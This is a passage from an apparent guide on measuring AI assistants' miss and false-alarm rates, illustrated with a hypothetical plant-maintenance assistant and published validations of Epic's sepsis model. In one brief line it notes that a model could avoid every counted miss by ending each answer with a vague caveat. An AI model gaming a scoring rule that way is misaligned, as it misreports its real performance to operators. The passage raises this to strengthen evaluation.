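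Estimating an error rate takes less testing than showing that no dangerous defect exists. Adelard is also pessimistic about testing, because testers can't infer what happens between the inputs they have tried and so would need to try every possible input to show that they had accounted for all defective behaviour. But they can estimate a rate from a random sample. If they draw 1,000 healthy records at random and the assistant flags 50, then 5% is a fair estimate of its false-positive rate, even if it treats similar records inconsistently, because random sampling doesn't assume consistency. The testers do need a representative set of cases with known answers, which a plant or hospital usually doesn't have.

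### Rare faults and doubtful answers

Suppose a site has 40 pumps and each develops a serious bearing fault about once in ten years. The site will have about four such faults a year. If the assistant misses 10% of them, the first miss will come after two and a half years on average. Developers can simulate faults to get more cases, but the National Academies warn that real data may differ from the simulated data a model was trained on, and a test on simulated faults carries the same risk.

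Even the base rate may be unknown. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, studied tools that look for security flaws in software. They found that the share of code with flaws is not typically known and that publications about AI models rarely give specificity. These gaps matter because readers then can't reconstruct the false-positive rate from the figures they do have:

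false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If a brochure gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%, the false-positive rate was 90% if half the test cases had the condition, but only 0.9% if 1% of them did.

The reference standard can be costly to obtain. Taking a pump apart means stopping it, so plants do it sparingly. Answers may also come late or remain in dispute. *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, a blog post by wildetruth about mass screening, contrasts several cases. When Danish doctors prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urine infection, a laboratory result three days later settles whether the patient had one. In breast screening, a biopsy may find abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and experts can disagree about whether this counts as cancer, since many such growths never progress. For lie detectors, there may be no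 way to establish who was lying.

Diagnosing a worn bearing seems more like diagnosing the urine infection, because a technician can remove the bearing and measure it. But two competent technicians could disagree about whether the same faint scratch is a "developing fault", which makes that label closer to the breast-screening case.

Mistakes in the recorded answers also distort the measured rates. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes a patient's true condition from the label in the data, and notes that random labelling mistakes raise the measured error even though the model may not perform worse. The effect can be very large when the condition is rare. Suppose technicians correctly record 80 of the 100 real faults in the original 10,000 records, but also record a fault on 1% of the healthy equipment, which adds 99 wrong labels. An assistant that was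 never wrong would flag only the 100 real faults. Because just 80 of those are among the 179 recorded faults, it would appear to miss the other 99, or 55%.

In medicine, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, calls for datasets to include a record of who chose the labels and how they produced them. It warns that any kind of label can be biased, whether it comes from expert opinion, an instrument or a stand-in measure such as the cost of someone's care. A plant could reasonably ask a supplier who labelled its "confirmed faults" and how.

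### Outcomes that only some cases reveal

Outcomes can also be missing because of earlier human decisions, and pretrial release is the standard example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a risk tool predicts whether the defendant would fail to return to court. The court can observe that outcome only if the judge releases the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that release doesn't depend on the judge alone, because the judge may set bail and the defendant may or may not pay it.

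In a hypothetical example, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 300. Of the 700 released, 70 fail to return to court. A risk tool, run afterwards on the same files, flags 40 of those 70 and misses 30, a miss rate of 43%. The tool also flags 180 of the 300 jailed defendants and doesn't flag the other 120. If all 180 would have failed to return and all 120 would have come back, the tool's miss rate over all 1,000 defendants is 30 out of 250, or 12%. If instead all 180 would have come back and all 120 would have failed to return, it is 150 out of 190, or 79%. The court's records are consistent with both figures because they don't show what the jailed defendants would have done, and ten times as many records of the same kind would still be consistent with both.

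Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the defendants in jail. Statisticians commonly assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that defendants who look alike in the records would behave alike whether or not the judge released them. This assumption fails if the judge noticed something in the courtroom that never reached the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that ignoring such private information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial results when the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm. To get single figures, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has some real chance of a recorded outcome, a condition called overlap.

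Overlap can also fail when some offenders are ineligible for bail, because no released defendant resembles them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this point and proposes using the experts' knowledge to infer some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable where the experts are right, but it also builds any mistake they share into the inferred outcomes.

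*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers take the defendants whom lenient judges released and let the tool choose which of them to jail until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how often the remaining defendants failed to return with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did, so they don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. The comparison can show a court whether the tool would have done better than the stricter judge, but it doesn't give the tool's miss rate.

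Maintenance records have the same gap. Technicians open pumps that sound wrong or run hot, so the records don't show whether a pump that seemed fine had a fault. An experienced technician may also hear something that the assistant's sensors don't pick up, so the opened pumps may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't capture. Scheduled overhauls are valuable because they reveal the condition of pumps that nobody suspected, provided someone writes down what the old bearing looked like.

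### Warnings that prevent the event, and workflows that do not exist yet

If a plant counts a fault only when a pump fails, a repair that prevents a failure also removes the evidence that the alert was right. The assistant therefore looks less accurate as operators act on more of its correct alerts. Suppose it flags 90 worn bearings and misses ten, and operators replace 80 of the 90 before the pumps fail. The failure log then contains 20 pumps, ten that the assistant flagged and ten that it missed. Its miss rate looks like 50% instead of 10%, and the 80 alerts that led to repairs look like false alarms.

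The plant can avoid this by examining each bearing it removes, but doctors often have no similar check. Yang and colleagues give the example of early antibiotics, which change whether a patient dies, the outcome a model was predicting. If the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have been in danger.

The problem also affects data from before the assistant was introduced. A plant that already replaces bearings when vibration rises will have few recorded failures, mostly ones that gave little warning. Testing an assistant on those failures would mean testing it on unusually hard cases.

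Other cases can't exist until the assistant is running. If the plant introduces a language model to answer operators' questions, nobody has a record of those questions beforehand. Engineers can invent some, but operators on a night shift may ask about different things in different words.

Old records can also contain information that won't be available in the new workflow. Yang and colleagues describe research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models received only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models still came close to the published performance of models with the full record. An unplanned blood test, for example, is a good sign of trouble because a clinician who orders one is often already worried. A hospital that wants a warning before anyone is worried won't have that order to give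 the model. It can use its old records to measure how well the model does when a clinician already suspects a problem, but it has to measure the miss rate without that suspicion separately.

### Why misses go unnoticed

When a false alarm sends a technician to a healthy machine, the technician complains. A miss prompts no visit, so it is discovered only if the fault shows up in some other way and someone then checks and finds that the assistant had processed the record without giving an alert. If a scheduled overhaul replaces a worn bearing first, the miss may never be discovered.

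This makes an operator's log far more informative about the false-alarm rate than about the miss rate. In the original example, an operator who follows up every alert finds 90 faults and 495 false alarms, but the 9,415 records without alerts could contain ten more faults or a hundred.

| Faults among the records without an alert | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 10% |
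| 100 | 5.0% | 53% |

Because faults are rare, the log is enough to calculate the false-positive rate almost exactly. The miss rate could be almost anything, and only checking records without an alert can narrow it down.

The imbalance can also lead a plant to choose a worse setting. After enough complaints about false alarms, a manager may raise the threshold. In the earlier example, going from the middle to the high setting removes about 400 false alarms, which staff notice and welcome. It also adds 20 misses that don't appear in the daily log.

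Errors can go unnoticed even in published research. Mezzi and colleagues describe two studies of security flaws in software libraries. Both used automated tools on collections too large to check by hand. Other researchers later found that both sets of results were largely wrong. Neither study had reported how uncertain its results were.

In some fields, false alarms stay hidden. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working with a company that made very small loans. The company had a record of the miss when a loan officer approved a borrower who defaulted, but it had no repayment data when an officer refused someone who would have repaid. Its records therefore made it easy to test a model that was stricter than the officers but impossible to test one that was more lenient. According to D'Amour, the uncertainty about a model that has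 never made live decisions grows with the share of applicants whom officers refused but the model would have accepted.

Anyone planning to collect error rates should therefore ask which decisions make the outcome observable. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so it can't see which refusals were wrong. In the plant, the outcome is known only after an inspection, which is triggered by an alert, so misses go unseen. D'Amour adds that the two errors can affect different people. The lender loses money on the defaults it sees, while the applicant is harmed by a wrong refusal that the lender doesn't see. The party that keeps the records may have little reason to look for the missing errors.

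### Errors in free text

Errors are easy to define for an assistant that only raises alerts. A language model might instead write: "Vibration on pump 4 is slightly up, probably because of the recent coupling change. Continue to monitor." If the pump's bearing is worn, this answer could count as a miss because it includes no instruction to inspect the bearing, or as a correct alert because it reports the increased vibration. Adelard observes that tasks of this kind may have no single objectively correct answer for each input. Counting errors first requires a scoring rule that classifies each answer as an alert or no alert.

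The choice of rule can change the error rates more than a new model would. Suppose engineers collect 100 answers about faulty pumps and 900 about healthy ones, and sort them as follows.

| What the answer does | Faulty pumps | Healthy pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Urges a prompt inspection | 60 | 27 |
| Mentions a concern but advises only monitoring | 25 | 153 |
| Mentions no concern | 15 | 720 |

If any mention of a concern counts as an alert, the miss rate is 15% and the false-positive rate is 20%. If only a call for prompt inspection counts, the miss rate is 40% and the false-positive rate is 3%. A supplier could truthfully advertise either the 15% miss rate or the 3% false-positive rate, but the assistant does not achieve both under the same rule. Under the first rule, a model could also avoid every miss by ending each answer with a vague caveat such as "early wear cannot be excluded".

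The rule also has to cover answers that are partly right. Suppose 15 of the 60 calls for inspection send the technician to check the seal when the seal is fine and the bearing is worn. If the plant cares only whether someone goes to the pump, these are correct alerts. If the technician will check the seal and leave, each is both a miss for the bearing and a false alarm for the seal, and the usual two-by-two table has no cell for an answer that is both.

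Engineers may prefer to score individual statements, since an answer with nine true statements and one invented one would count as wrong if scored as a whole, but 90% right if scored by statement. They then can't calculate a false-positive rate, because nobody can count the false statements that a model could have written but didn't. They can still report the share of the model's statements that are false, which is one minus the precision. To count misses, they also need a list of the points that a good answer should have contained.

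The scoring rule should depend on what the operator will do with the answer. If operators act only on a clear call for inspection, only that should count as an alert. Engineers should write the rule before they see the answers, because otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the best result. Two people who grade the same answers separately will soon find out whether the rule is clear enough to use.

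### Expert estimates

A plant could ask several engineers to estimate the assistant's error rates, since engineers often estimate quantities that haven't been measured. In a structured elicitation, each expert privately gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and an organiser combines the results. Some methods also include questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

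Pump specialists probably know the base rate of bearing faults better than the supplier does, and they may suspect that the assistant will struggle just after start-up. Their range for the miss rate can help the plant plan a trial and give it a starting estimate to correct with the results. Suppose the experts' best estimate is 15%, and they give it about as much weight as evidence from 20 faults, three of which the assistant missed. If the assistant then misses eight of the first 20 real faults, the combined estimate is 11 out of 40, or about 28%. After a few hundred faults, the experts' opinion would hardly affect the estimate, but without a trial the estimate depends entirely on their opinion.

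The evidence on how accurately experts estimate error rates is indirect. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* cites decades of research in which statistical models predicted better than people, and Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that people were poor at rejecting wrong answers from language models. Both findings concern individual cases, and someone who misjudges those might still estimate an average well. The findings therefore don't show that experts' estimates of error rates are bad, but they give a plant reason to ask for evidence of the estimates' accuracy.

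There is also reason to trust experts' estimates less for misses than for false alarms. People learn to estimate well by finding out how their earlier estimates turned out. An engineer who has worked with five assistants has seen a great many false alarms, but only the misses that happened to be discovered, and so will tend to underestimate the miss rate. Asking more engineers won't correct this if they all have the same gap in their experience or have all read the same marketing material.

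A plant can test its experts before relying on them. It could describe several assistants that other sites have already validated, hide the results, and ask the experts for a range that they are 90% sure contains each assistant's miss rate. If half of the true rates fall outside these ranges, the experts' range for the new assistant is much too narrow.

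## Why figures from development or other sites do not settle the question

Suppliers often say they already know the assistant's error rates, because their developers have tested it or another plant is using it. Such figures can be honest and still be wrong for the next plant. Some overstate how well the assistant did even in the supplier's own setting. Others are accurate for the records they came from, but the next plant has different faults, sensors or alert settings.

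### Test results that flatter the assistant

If developers pick the best of forty versions and report its score on the records they used to choose it, the score can be considerably too good by chance. Suppose each version would miss 10% of faults in the long run, and the developers test them all on the same 100 faults. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one version misses four or fewer. The developers would pick that version and report a miss rate of 4% or less. This bias always favours the supplier, but it is usually smaller than in this example because versions of the same model tend to make similar errors.

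Leakage is a different problem, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data or the model's inputs. Suppose each of 50 pumps produced 20 daily records before it failed, and the developers put a random 80% of the records into the training set. Almost every pump in the test set will also be in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising the quirks of individual pumps, which won't help it with a new pump. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a pump's records in the same set. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of checks for decision-support systems, cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan showing that leakage and unrepresentative test samples systematically inflate published results.

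A model's inputs can also reveal what people already suspect, as orders for unplanned blood tests do. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. The headline of the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says the model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

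### Different cases, equipment and thresholds

The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate, and a change in the kind of case can also alter the miss rate and the false-positive rate. If the plant assistant catches 95% of severe faults and 60% of slight ones at every site, it will miss a larger share of all faults at sites where a higher proportion are slight.

| | Severe faults | Slight faults | Caught | Miss rate |
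|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's test** | 80 | 20 | 88 | 12% |
| **New plant** | 20 | 80 | 67 | 33% |

The supplier probably collected its faults from pumps that had broken down, so most were severe. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) expect the same problem with a system for recognising skin cancer. Its developers trained it on photographs of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, so it may do worse at screening the general public. The mix of cases can also change at a single site. Challen and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury that raised more false alarms as the condition became less common.

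A system's performance can also depend on the equipment that supplies its data. Challen and colleagues describe an eye-disease system that worked on scans from one make of machine but not another, until its developers added a step to standardise the images. In a plant, a new vibration sensor or a different sampling rate could cause the same problem.

Two sites can use the same threshold and get very different error rates. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software to hospitals, supplies an index that estimates a patient's risk of dying. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies that set the index's threshold at 45. Among patients with advanced cancer, the index missed 37% of deaths and wrongly flagged 30% of survivors. Among adults aged 65 or over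 in the south-eastern United States, it missed 77% of deaths and wrongly flagged 2% of survivors.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, counting any score of 6 or more as an alert. The paper's figures give these four groups:

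| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, so the model's 33% was only somewhat better than chance. It added even less to what doctors were already doing, because only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly.

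Epic had reported better results than the University of Michigan researchers found, but the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the billing codes it used were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan patients also came from a different hospital system and later years. The two sets of results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

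A more recent study shows the effect of changing only the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing clinicians the scores. Under three accepted definitions, the same encounters included 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 sepsis cases, and the model's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively.

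### What AUROC measures

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, as the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to a randomly chosen case without it.

Suppose three faulty pumps score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four healthy ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty pump has the higher score in nine of the 12 possible pairs of a faulty and a healthy pump, so the AUROC is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant misses one of the three faults and raises one false alarm. If a software change halves every score, the ranking stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.75, but no pump reaches 0.5 and the assistant misses every fault. An AUROC of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the assistant is right 75% of the time or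 misses 25% of faults.

AUROC also depends on which cases are included. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under the sepsis definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A model can get a high overall AUROC by ranking very sick patients above those with minor problems such as a sprained ankle, whom doctors can already tell apart without help.

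### The spread between hospitals

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. For the first sepsis model, they found three studies covering 11 sites, with a mean AUROC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, which was still below the range Epic had reported.

The 95% confidence interval for the mean AUROC was 0.61 to 0.70. This interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range a single hospital can expect, and five of the 11 sites fell outside it. Larger studies would not have reduced this variation. Most of the sites had tens of thousands of encounters, enough to measure each site's AUROC to within about 0.01 or 0.02, and Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation to real differences between the results rather than chance. More data from one hospital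 makes its own figure more precise but does not make that figure a more accurate estimate for another hospital.

Nine of the 11 results came from a single study of nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at the hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Hospitals with many such patients may well be the most interested in a sepsis warning.

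Some of Epic's figures were too high, but its index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate had a mean AUROC of 0.79 in outside studies, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own. Results for different hospitals and patient groups still ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a hospital could not rely on the average to predict its own result. Patel and colleagues add that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published, which would make their averages too high.

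### Epic's reply and the newer model

Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. Its current sepsis model can be adjusted to each hospital's data, and a spokesperson cited an independent validation at four health systems. The company also said it already advises customers to validate its tools locally.

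The objection is fair. In the validation that Epic cites, Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters and found that the newer model outperformed the original at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the company's figures were not inflated this time. The older results still matter to many hospitals, though, because more than 100 organisations were using the original model in August 2025.

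To compare the four health systems, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. They therefore chose the 40% miss rate, and the other figures show the drawbacks of that choice.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | False-positive rate | Alerts that are real | Sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan** | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 4.1% |
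| **Oregon** | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 6.4% |
| **Emory (Georgia)** | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 3.5% |
| **MetroHealth (Ohio)** | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 1.8% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could not assume it would have the same miss rate. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 was needed to catch 60% of cases, so a threshold of 37 would have missed more than 40%. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more common at Oregon.

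The table also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases counted as misses, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%. The number of patients the model can help therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts.

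All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own historical data before using it, so Wong and colleagues in effect tested four related models. They say they can't comment on how the model performs without that adjustment. Another hospital that adjusts the model to its own patients will have a fifth version, with error rates that nobody has measured.

The model's alerts were also live during the test, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. The recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

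### Systems that carried over well

Some systems maintain their performance at new sites. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how Duke University Hospital integrated a model called Sepsis Watch into its emergency department's work. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) then tested the model on about 205,000 encounters at four emergency departments in a community health system, and *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. The Sepsis ImmunoScore had an AUROC of 0.85 on the patients used to develop it and 0.81 on patients from elsewhere, according to *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*.

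*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, which covers 91 studies of sepsis models, reports a median AUROC of 0.886 when researchers tested predictions made six hours before sepsis began. The median was 0.783 when they used external data and tested predictions from the patient's whole stay. The two medians come from different studies, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the models.

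Researchers know little about why some models transfer. Futoma and colleagues (2021) found little work on the question, and there are too few successes to answer it, though some features recur among them. Sepsis Watch, for example, moved from one emergency department to others, so it did the same job at the same stage of care. Sepsis may also be easier to predict at that stage. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's newer model, when predicting sepsis within eight hours, had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

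Local adjustment can restore some of the performance a model loses at a new site. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 at a new site and recovered to 0.75 after refitting. The eye-scan system worked on a second machine once its inputs looked the same as before. But a similar setting isn't always necessary. Challen and colleagues mention a sepsis system that was trained in intensive care and also worked in a community hospital.

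The most reassuring outside result for a plant would come from the same kind of pump, with the same sensors, doing the same work. Even then, a stable AUROC would show only that the model's ability to rank cases had carried over, and the plant would still have to measure the error rates at its own threshold.

### What an outside figure is good for

An outside figure can give a plant a starting estimate. Suppose three other plants report miss rates of 8%, 15% and 30% for the plant assistant. The average is about 18%, but the range is more useful, because the new plant's rate could easily fall anywhere in it or somewhat outside it. A trial should be able to tell an 8% miss rate from a 30% one. If the assistant would be acceptable at 8% and useless at 30%, the plant can't decide before the trial whether to use it.

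The best result from a comparable plant can serve as a target. If the software misses 8% of faults at a similar site but 35% in the new plant's trial, something may be wrong with the installation, such as a sensor that reports in different units. Without the outside figure, the engineers might accept 35% as the best the software could do.

Outside studies are perhaps most useful for finding weak points. A hospital that reads the sepsis studies will know to check the newer model on patients without an early blood count and on those in intensive care. A plant can ask the supplier for results by fault severity, pump type and operating state, then add extra cases to its trial for the conditions in which the assistant did badly. It should also ask which version and threshold produced the figures, what counted as a fault, and whether any pump appeared in both the training and the test records.

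Poor results at other sites can be enough to reject a product. If an assistant has missed most faults at several similar plants, a plant manager can reasonably refuse to pay for a trial until the supplier explains what has changed. Good results at those plants would justify a trial, but the manager would still need the trial's results before relying on the assistant.

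## How the first error rates are measured

A plant that wants its own error rates for the assistant has to collect cases with known answers. Faults are much rarer than healthy records, so the number of faults usually limits what a trial can establish.

### How many faults a trial needs

Suppose the assistant misses two of the first 20 faults. The obvious estimate of its miss rate is 10%, but assistants with very different long-run rates could produce the same result. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. The lower limit is the miss rate at which the chance of two or more misses in 20 would be 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of two or fewer would be 2.5%.

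A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If the miss rate is p, the chance of catching one fault is 1 − p, and the chance of catching n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is close to 3 ÷ n unless n is very small.

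| Faults, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of faults, the plant has to test it on 299 faults, and the assistant has to catch every one. Collecting that many faults takes about 29,900 records if 1% of records contain a fault, and about 299,000 if 0.1% do. The site with 40 pumps and four serious bearing faults a year would need about 75 years.

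Even a good assistant will probably fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of faults, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Allowing one miss raises the number of faults needed to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. A plant that can't collect that many has to accept a looser target, such as 5%, or find another source of cases.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. In the original example, the assistant wrongly flagged 495 of 9,900 healthy records, which puts its false-alarm rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%. It missed 10 of the 100 faults in the same trial, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

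Engineers who count operating hours instead of cases have the same difficulty. Safety integrity levels are standard grades of how dependable a safety function has to be. According to Braband and Schäbe's *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a system needs three million failure-free hours to qualify for the lowest level through its record in use, and 300 million for the highest. A single machine would need about 340 years to reach the first figure and 34,000 to reach the second. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself. That analysis may reveal weaknesses, but it can't provide the missing error rate.

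### Independent and representative cases

The formula multiplies the chances for separate faults together, which is correct only if missing one fault doesn't make another miss more likely. Suppose the plant's 300 faulty records come from 15 pumps, with 20 daily records each. If the assistant tends to catch all of a pump's records or none of them, the trial provides about as much information as 15 separate faults. Even if the assistant caught every fault, its miss rate could then be as high as 18%, although the formula would give 1% for 300 separate faults.

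Medical researchers cut brain recordings into many short windows. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) point out in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* that this makes a sample look larger without adding any people.

Figures in Adelard's 2021 report for ONR suggest how strongly errors can cluster. A program that tracked pedestrians through video missed about 24% of their appearances in individual frames. The average pedestrian appeared in roughly 240 frames, so if the misses had been independent, the program would have followed nearly everyone most of the time. Instead, it lost about 22% of the pedestrians for most of their time on screen. Adelard suggests that a detector may keep missing the same objects.

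The cases also have to resemble those the assistant will be used on. A 1% limit based on 299 severe faults, for example, wouldn't apply to slight wear. The safest sample is every fault that occurs in a stated period. If engineers pick the cases by hand, they may leave out the confusing ones.

### Ways to need fewer natural cases

The plant could build an enriched sample by combining 299 faults from several sites and past years with 1,000 healthy records. This sample can be used to estimate both the miss rate, which depends only on the faulty records, and the false-positive rate, which depends only on the healthy ones. Estimating what share of alerts will be real also requires a separate figure for the base rate of faults.

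Enrichment adds the assumption that the chosen faults resemble the plant's future faults and that the chosen healthy records resemble its ordinary ones. The assumption often fails for the healthy records, because testers tend to pick machines that are clearly in good condition, and these are less likely to cause false alarms than a borderline pump.

Sukhbaatar, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, combined 11 studies of commercial software that detects fractures in X-rays. The pooled sensitivity and specificity were both about 92%, but specificity varied widely between studies. One product, Rayvolve, wrongly flagged about 30% of the X-rays without fractures in one study and 9% in another. Sukhbaatar and colleagues think the variation probably reflects the range of settings, from test sets with many fractures to ordinary emergency departments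 with few. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways.

**Seeded and simulated faults.** Engineers can fit a worn bearing to a test pump, or add the vibration pattern of a known fault to a healthy record. They can use these cases to estimate the system's miss rate for the kinds of fault they thought to create. The cases are little help in estimating false alarms, which tend to come from harmless oddities that nobody would think to simulate.

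Testing with artificial faults adds the assumption that the assistant responds to them as it would to natural ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues illustrate the risk with 10,000 artificial patients. A model scored an AUROC of 0.961 on them, but the researchers had generated each patient's outcome from the same facts they gave the model. They say the score reflects how they made the data rather than the model's skill.

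A plant can check the assumption with a few natural faults. If the assistant catches 299 of 300 seeded faults but only 17 of 20 natural ones, the seeded faults were almost certainly easier. If the natural faults were no harder, the chance of three or more misses in 20 would be less than one in 10,000.

**Conservative Bayesian inference.** An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every possible miss rate, and updates it with the trial's results. Engineers rarely know enough to specify a full prior. In the conservative method that Adelard sets out, they state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the miss rate is below 1%". Many priors fit that statement, and the engineers use the one that gives the least support to the claim they want to make.

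Suppose they want to claim that the miss rate is below some limit p. They begin with confidence θ that it is below a stricter figure, ε, and the assistant then catches n faults without a miss. The worst prior puts all the favourable probability right at ε and all the rest just above p, which gives:

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε at 1% and p at 5%, the number of faults needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence.

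| Starting confidence that the miss rate is below 1% | Faults needed, all caught, to claim it is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 70% | 51 |
| 90% | 19 |

The zero-miss formula, which uses no prior, requires 59. Its "95% confidence" means something slightly different, but the comparison shows that the Bayesian method greatly reduces testing only when engineers are already quite sure. The method also can't raise their confidence in the claim they started with. If they are 90% confident that the miss rate is below 1% and want to support that same claim, the worst prior puts all the probability just below and just above 1%. Their confidence then stays at 90% no matter how many faults the assistant catches.

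The method can support either error rate, though plants will rarely need it for false alarms. Adelard describes it as absolutely conservative and considers it consistent with ONR's principles, which accept a review of comparable precedents where reliability data are unavailable. The method is conservative about whatever the engineers leave unstated, but it relies on their starting confidence being justified. For a new kind of assistant with few precedents, the 90% may be little more than an opinion, in which case the 19 faults would be much weaker evidence than they appear.

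### Four stages of testing

Developers of medical software usually collect evidence in stages, and a plant could do the same. Each stage keeps everything from the previous one fixed and adds something new.

| Stage | Frozen | Who sees the output | What testers measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrospective test** | Model and threshold | Testers | Both error rates on old cases | Whether live data give the same rates |
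| **Silent trial** | Also the live data connection | Testers | Both error rates on current cases | How people will respond to alerts |
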